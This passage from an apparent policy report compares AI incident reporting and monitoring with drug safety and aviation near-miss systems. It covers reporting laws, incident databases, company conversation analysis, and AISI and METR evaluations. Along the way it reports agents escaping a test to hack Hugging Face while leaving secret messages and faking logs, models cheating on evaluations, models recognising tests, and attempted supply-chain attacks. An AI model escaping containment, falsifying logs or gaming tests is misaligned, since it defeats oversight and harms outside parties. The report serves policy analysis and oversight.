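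The division of labour in the vaccine cases should carry over quite well to AI. People on the spot reported something odd, permanent staff checked it, officials imposed a temporary halt, and the committee decided on the longer-term response. None of these steps depends on the product being a medicine. A halt may be easier for AI, since OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o. Public AI incident databases work somewhat like spontaneous reporting, and they also lack a denominator.

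The same statistics also apply to AI deployment. A company that checks a dashboard every day at the 5% significance level will eventually see an alarm about a harmless update, and much sooner if it tracks many measures. With 20 independent measures, the chance of at least one false alarm on a single day is 64%. Staff who have chased several false alarms may ignore a real one. Sequential methods would help, provided the company decides before the release what it will count and for how long.

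The timescale is harder to transfer. A drug is the same molecule ten years after approval, so evidence about it keeps accumulating. The median time before the first serious safety event, 4.2 years, is about 20 times the usual gap between OpenAI's flagship releases. Even the 319 days before the rotavirus vaccine suspension is longer than most models remain the flagship.

Frequent model changes also weaken the tests. In the example above, monitors need nine cases to raise the alarm when they expect three. If the company replaces the model when they would have expected only one case so far, and the count starts again, they need five cases and would usually miss a risk that had tripled. They could combine the counts from both versions, but only if the new model shares the fault, and they often do not know whether it does.

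The number of users partly makes up for this. Almost 8 million Americans received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in eight weeks. A chatbot with 800 million weekly users reaches that many people in under two hours, if they are spread evenly over the week. If someone with access to the records were counting harms, they could therefore detect fast-appearing ones within days, even for a model that lasts only a few months.

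There is often no agreement on what to count when monitoring AI for harm. Intussusception shows up on a scan, doctors agree on what it is, and hospital records from before the vaccine showed how common it was. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has no agreed test and no good baseline rate. There is also no standard dose, since one user may ask for a recipe and another may talk for four hours a day. People who are already lonely or ill may also use chatbots more, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would be misleading. Companies could avoid this problem by giving an update to a random half of users and comparing the two halves, as in a drug trial.

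Some AI incidents look more like the clots of April 2021. When an agent breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's systems, most experts would agree on what happened, and the number expected by chance is close to zero, so one confirmed case is enough to justify calling a committee. Medicine's methods for distinguishing a small rise in a common illness from chance are more useful for AI's gradual effects on users' minds, work and relationships, but most of the definitions those methods need are still missing.

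## Incident reporting and its deadlines

Doctors and patients can report a drug's suspected side effects, but the new AI laws put the duty to report incidents mainly on the companies that build the models. These companies have between 24 hours and 15 days to report. The laws cover so few kinds of event that the best-known AI incident of 2026 did not qualify in California, according to the officials who receive the reports.

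### The legal deadlines

The table shows the main duties as they stood in December 2026, along with one American proposal.

| Law | Who must report | First report due | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority | In practice, 2 December 2027 at the earliest |
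| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or a safety agency for the 24-hour report | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
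| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from very large models | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not law |

The EU has two separate incident-reporting duties, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), one of which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the outcomes that make an incident "serious": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A recruitment system that illegally rejected women could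 therefore be reportable even if it injured nobody.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, less than a month before they were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late technical standards and slow preparation by member states among the reasons. The rules for the uses listed in the Act will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter of the Act, but it probably has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

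The other duty, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, does set deadlines. It gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

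Companies that sign the Code must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must watch the press, research papers and incident databases for problems with their models, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. These duties may matter more than the deadlines, because they make companies look for incidents.

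### California's short list

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require actual harm:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
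- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

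Spies could therefore copy a company's best model and, as long as nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under SB 53. The EU's Code would require a report within five days. SB 53 also probably does not cover a chatbot's role in a single suicide, because the developer has not lost control of the model in the usual sense and the death toll is far below 50.

New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines than California for much the same events. The final version of New York's law, which the governor signed in March 2026, adopted some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois categories, as listed in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, closely match California's four. The rules in both states cover only events that hardly ever happen, but from January companies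 will have to report them about five times as fast as in California.

Congress may yet replace all three state laws. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make companies report critical incidents to federal regulators and would block state laws on frontier models for three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

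### When the deadline starts

All these deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of a possible incident, but the laws define that moment differently. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it runs from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which describes the December 2025 version of the law. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

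When the deadline starts running could matter more than how many hours it allows. A company with a strong suspicion might investigate for three weeks before it "determined" anything, and New York's 72 hours would start only then. In Illinois, the same company would probably have had to report in the first week.

A shorter reporting deadline does not reduce detection delay. If nobody notices a fault for 170 days, the authorities receive a report by day 185 under a 15-day limit and by day 173 under a 72-hour limit, about 6% sooner. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face that month. If the incident had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, the Code's five-day limit on 25 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of those dates.

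By the time a company learns of an incident, it may have overwritten the records of the early signs, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission therefore wants companies to keep records continuously. A report written within three days may explain very little if the logs are incomplete.

### Incidents during internal testing

Much of the most worrying behaviour occurs in tests, where testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and companies have a good argument for not reporting all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, at rates of 8–14%, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. At those rates, a company that ran 10,000 similar tests would see 800 to 1,400 attempts. A duty to report each one would overwhelm the recipient and might encourage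 companies to run easier tests.

But the argument is weak once a model gets out of the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and the harm the agents did there would have been the same outside a test.

SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it.

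Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. He was clearly right about the three categories that require harm. The deception category is less clear, because METR and Redwood published evidence 16 days later that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a deception test, and OpenAI could reply that it did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The law initially leaves that judgement to the developer.

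Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could describe weaknesses that never become reportable incidents, but they arrive on a schedule, like a committee's reports, and the developers write them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover more kinds of event than SB 53 but exclude more tests. A company would have to report a model that concealed its actions from a monitoring system, or pursued a goal nobody intended, even if it did no damage. But the bill would only require reports of events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an event identical to the July breach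 would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers.

Under the bill's definitions, red-teaming has to take place "in a controlled environment", so one could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company could rely on that phrase instead. The bill's sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill on 23 July. The text was already ten days old by then, which may be why it fits the breach so badly.

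OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### What the authorities have published

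Neither California nor the EU appears to have published any incident reports. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals, so the first official figures will appear at least a year after the reporting law took effect.

Those figures may be hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the threshold or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

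The state has few ways to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is roughly what has happened. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May, in which agents hijacked a German website, and the Attorney General has opened an investigation into the July breach. Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered none of these additional incidents.

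Europe's figures are also hard to find. Uuk reported that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests the companies had not already reported them all. Some may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, and others happened before the Commission could enforce the duty to report.

California could have chosen a more open system. SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended reporting of adverse events. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarises one option as a public incident registry like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Confidentiality has advantages, because a report may describe an unfixed security hole. But it also keeps outside experts, including members of most advisory committees,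 from learning from the filings unless officials share them.

Officials' duties after receiving a report vary by jurisdiction. Under the AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of hearing of a serious incident in a high-risk system. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public, but it has no deadline. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or other state agencies. The law does not require it to consult outside experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) includes how to sort incident information in its list of choices that will shape California's system for years. It also calls on the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

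### Databases built from the press

Because official filings are secret, most published counts of AI incidents come from two public databases. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs one of them, the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report. Editors decide whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving AI, and group reports about the same event under a single number. Outside researchers have coded some, but not all, of the incidents by type of harm.

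The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched its AI incidents monitor in 2023. It uses software rather than submissions to find events, scanning news from around the world and grouping articles about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident if it led to harm, or as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm.

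Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, or about 30 a month in the second year. The OECD's monitor was recording several hundred a month by early 2026. This tenfold gap suggests that neither database measures the true number of incidents. Software can read far more stories than volunteers can, but it can also count one incident twice or mistake a story about a possible danger for an actual incident.

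In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items of information, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission wants incident reporting under the AI Act to match it where possible. If other governments used the same framework, they could at least compare their figures.

Both databases depend on what journalists notice. The false advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave about bereavement fares became news because the passenger took the airline to a tribunal. Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot never find out or don't complain, and editors would seldom run the story if they did complain. Journalists' interest also rises after a scandal. They looked much harder for runaway agents after July 2026, so a jump in the autumn counts may reflect their effort as much as the agents' behaviour.

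Incidents inside AI companies are even harder to count. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model, and that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not prove they had no such failures. A count based on press reports will therefore make companies that disclose their failures look worse than companies that hide them.

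### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would not give an incident rate without a measure of how much people use AI. Reports of drug side effects have the same limitation. The AI Incident Database grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT went from about 300 million weekly users to more than 800 million. If the whole industry had grown at that rate, incidents per user would have fallen by about 40%.

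The example is crude because many incidents in the database have nothing to do with chatbots, and someone who uses ChatGPT for hours a day counts the same as someone who asks it one question a week. The right denominator depends on the harm. For self-driving cars it is miles driven, for an agent with access to a company's files it might be hours of unsupervised work, and for escapes from a test environment it would be the number of test runs. Companies have most of these figures but publish few of them.

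These databases are more useful to a committee as collections of cases than as statistics. A list of thirty chatbot failures in hospitals can show experts how such failures happen and which safeguards keep failing, even if nobody knows how common the failures are. But a committee would be unwise to rely on these databases to tell a minister that hospital failures had doubled.

### Near misses in aviation

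On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The United flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes. They are also easy to hide because they leave no wreckage and the people who know most about them are usually those who made the mistake.

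Pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could take away their licences, so the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has had NASA run it since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use it.

NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from each report. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. To encourage reporting, the FAA also usually waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. Pilots who broke the rule deliberately or committed another violation in the past five years do not qualify.

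The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, or roughly 400 every working day, and has collected more than two million. Its permanent staff of retired pilots, controllers and other specialists read them. If a report describes an immediate hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They also put a selection in a public database that researchers can search for slower study.

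Even two million reports don't show how often something goes wrong, because reporting is voluntary. Pilots have a stronger reason to report than cabin crew because they have a licence to protect. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how common a problem is. The FAA does know how many flights it handles, about 45,000 a day, so the system receives roughly six reports per thousand flights.

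AI has nothing on this scale, and the laws in the table largely do not cover near misses. SB 53's deception category is a partial exception, since it requires no injury. California also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Companies have little reason to volunteer these reports, because reporting does not protect them from penalties. In the EU, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker protection than pilots get.

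Employees are probably the best source of reports about near misses, because they see the tests. SB 53 protects certain staff from retaliation when they report dangers, and exempts their reports from the public records law. Starting in 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports every year. These rules protect people who accuse their employer. A pilot who uses NASA's system normally reports their own mistake, and an engineer who had misconfigured a test environment would need an assurance like the pilot's to do the same.

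Some of aviation's advantages would be hard to copy. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft, so a report with the airline's name removed could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers would recognize OpenAI in an account of 700 agents attacking a software host, however carefully NASA edited it. Airlines also have less to lose by sharing safety lessons than AI companies do, because competitors might learn what a model can do from an account of how it escaped.

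Aviation also changes more slowly than AI. A confusing approach chart stays confusing until somebody redraws it, so a report from last year may still prevent an accident. But a near miss caused by one version of an AI agent may not recur after the next update.

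## Continuous monitoring by companies, institutes and outside evaluators

In continuous monitoring, permanent staff or software look for problems, whereas an incident report depends on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it. AI companies examine records of how people use their products, government institutes test new models, and a few independent evaluators examine companies' internal data.

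### How companies analyse conversations

Every conversation with ChatGPT or Claude passes through its developer's servers, so the developer has far more evidence about its product than anyone else. But there are too many conversations for staff to read, and many are private. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that analyses them in bulk. A Claude model summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. Analysts normally see only the groups that pass.

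Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In real conversations, Clio found a network of accounts using similar requests to produce spam for search engines. The pattern was visible only across many accounts, so someone reading one conversation at a time would probably have missed it.

This kind of analysis can also supply the denominator that public incident databases lack. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. An outside committee could not have produced this estimate without OpenAI's data.

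The privacy rules can hide rare problems. If a company samples a million conversations and a fault affects one in 100,000, the sample will contain about ten examples. If the system hides groups with fewer than 50 users, analysts won't see them. The company could take a larger sample or lower the limit, but a lower limit would make it easier to identify individuals. Some business customers also have agreements that stop the company from keeping their conversations. No company can see what users do with an answer after they close the window.

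### How quickly companies detect misuse

To stop deliberate misuse, a company has to identify the accounts responsible. During conversations, it runs classifiers, models that score text for signs of forbidden use. These can block an answer or flag the account for an investigator, who looks for related accounts, bans them and may warn the victims.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they uncover. These reports seldom give both the date the misuse began and the date the company noticed it, so outsiders can rarely calculate the detection delay. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic investigated for ten days and told the public on 13 November. In August 2025, it had described another Chinese group that used Claude in a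 nine-month campaign against Vietnamese infrastructure.

Faults in a model can be much quicker to find than a careful attacker, who can look like an ordinary programmer for months. OpenAI withdrew a flawed version of o4-mini in less than a week because the amount of flagged content had risen. A fault like that shows up in the totals because it affects many users at once.

Companies cannot monitor open-weight models in this way, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Misuse that a company can detect today may therefore be possible within months on models that no company monitors. However, AISI cautioned that its comparison did not predict when open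 models would match the latest jumps in ability.

### The British and American institutes

The British government set up AISI in 2023. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and its budget is about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a much smaller staff. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year. The UN panel has three people to help with editing and drafting.

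In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff test models, read records of what AI agents did, and publish each result when it is ready. Between February and October 2026, AISI published about 40 posts, roughly one a week. Some of this work doesn't need a company's help. AISI studied how people use agents by analysing 177,000 agent tools, and in July it tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI.

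Permanent staff can also correct themselves quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In an annual report, the November estimate would have been out of date within three months.

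### The 2026 cyber tests

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model tries to carry out an attack without human help. The institute records how far the model gets, how long it takes and what it costs. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

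GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI planted weaknesses in its earlier ranges for models to find, but not in this one. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

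| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

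The tests have limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI has also found that a model's score and the apparent speed of progress both depend on how much computing power the tester allows.

The tests went out of date almost as quickly as committees' reports do. Five months is about twice the median gap between OpenAI's flagship releases. On the range, the two newest models differed only in time and cost, not in whether they succeeded. AISI can now tell that a model is at least this good, but it needs a harder test to measure how much better the next one is.

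Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. AISI's independent confirmation came out 89 days after the release. The institute may have told OpenAI and the British government earlier, but until then other governments and most companies had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

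Outside tests reveal little about what happens inside a company before a release. METR, which helped investigate the July breach, examined Anthropic more closely between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on staffing, computing power, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

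To find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR mainly used an index that combines a model's results on many tests. After October 2025, scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the METR team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, and they guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

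METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on evidence that readers cannot check. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could describe what kind of evidence was missing and whether it affected the conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. That is probably what a government would most want to know.

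The assessment covers one company. Much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it could have missed a slowdown in harder, more open-ended work. Staff impressions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls little weight.

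### What Anthropic's August report left out

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks its models pose. In the public version of the August 2026 report, the company said AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

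The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

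METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report learned this on 5 November, 113 days after the date the judgement applies to.

METR had raised a related concern in May 2026, when it concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claims about automated research (METR, 2026). It objected to a small staff survey with coarse questions, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Repeated reviews by the same people are valuable because the reviewers can check whether a company has fixed the weaknesses they found last time.

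### When committees discussed the findings

The table compares four findings with the first related discussion by a committee or similar body. The subjects match, but there is no public record that the members discussed these exact findings.

| Finding | Who found it, and when | When the public learned of it | Related committee work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude Code | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | International AI Safety Report covers state-backed AI cyberattacks, 3 February 2026 |
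| A model completes the attack on a small network | AISI, by April 2026 | April 2026 | UN panel covers the same model's hacking abilities, 1 July 2026 |
| AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic, by August 2026 | Partly in August 2026; METR's estimate on 5 November | EU scientific panel discusses AI that helps build its successors, 9 October; AI Board discusses automated AI research, 18 November |
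| Two models solve AISI's hardest range | AISI, by 13 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | None by 5 December; AI Board next meets in early March 2027 |

Committees covered the first two findings about two to three months after the public learned of them. In the case of Anthropic's research, the EU's experts discussed the subject almost four weeks before METR published its estimate, so they had much less evidence with which to answer the question.

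AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November but did not publish its results until 1 December. The EU's AI Board met on 18 November and the scientific panel on 23 November, so neither body could have seen the results by then unless AISI shared them privately.

Monitoring can also be slow. METR estimates that the acceleration began around October 2025, so the public waited about 13 months for an independent measurement. Some of that delay was unavoidable because it takes several models to confirm a new trend, and the rest came from waiting for access.

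### Dependence on companies' permission

AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and METR can study a company's internal data only if the company invites it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests even during the assessment. An evaluator that embarrasses one company might worry about losing access to the others.

Anthropic responds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it for money. METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Claude. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so it does not rely on a single evaluator. It has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

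The terms of access have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report, relied only on Anthropic's internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR saw far more material for the November assessment, though a smaller share of it became public. Deeper access seems to make secrecy harder to avoid, because the most informative evidence is often what competitors would most like to have.

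Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives the strongest argument against relying on evaluators' private judgement. Auditors can work in private when their profession agrees on what to measure, as accountants broadly do. Researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so they need public evidence to criticise each other's methods and develop standards. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other laboratories go faster. Both arguments are reasonable. A government official or a committee member with the right clearance could perhaps read the full version. That would partly address McCandlish's concern, but most researchers would still lack the evidence Cotra says they need.

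### Tests that models recognise

An AISI experiment in April 2026 showed how a model can recognise a test. AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw into a sealed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research.

Whether a model suspects a test matters less for some results than for others. A model that breaks into a hardened network has shown that it can, even if it knew the network was simulated, but one that fails might be either incapable or holding back. Good behaviour during a test is similarly weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Monitoring real use partly solves this problem, because models then have less reason to suspect a test, but it detects dangerous behaviour only after someone could have been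 harmed.

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security and, by late September, had published a simulated test for the same behaviour. In that test, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A standing committee would have found it hard to turn an incident into a working test so quickly.

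### Privacy, security and cost

With more monitoring, more people and programs handle sensitive information. Users tell chatbots about their health and their relationships, and a company that keeps every conversation for safety creates a target for thieves. Systems like Clio reduce this risk by showing analysts groups of conversations instead of individual ones, but they miss rare cases.

Secrets could also leak from outside evaluators. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and others later probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information and treated both incidents as near misses. Anthropic limits this risk by giving METR's staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access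 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The cost is modest compared with what AI companies spend. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have cost about $2,000, so most of the expense was the five months of skilled work on the range. METR's assessment took about 140 working days. Assessing three companies this way every quarter would take six or seven full-time people, who would need to understand frontier AI and not work for the companies that build it.

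The part-time, 20-member committee in the earlier example had 160 working days a year left after its meetings. METR's study of one question at one company would have used most of them.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

Software can detect a danger without anyone responding. OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages, according to his parents' lawsuit, and no one heeded the early signs of the July breach for weeks. Part of the difficulty is the number of false alarms. If 800 million people each have one conversation a week, and a classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000, it produces 8,000 false alarms a week. Sixteen reviewers could clear them if each checked 100 every workday, but a classifier that wrongly flagged ten times as many conversations would need 160 reviewers.

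Companies can respond by hiring more reviewers, ranking alerts by severity, or using AI to screen them first. Outside evaluators have also begun to test the monitoring, and AISI and METR have deliberately attacked companies' internal systems to see what they miss. These tests can show whether a system would raise an alert, but the company still has to make someone responsible for responding to it.

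### Findings without authority

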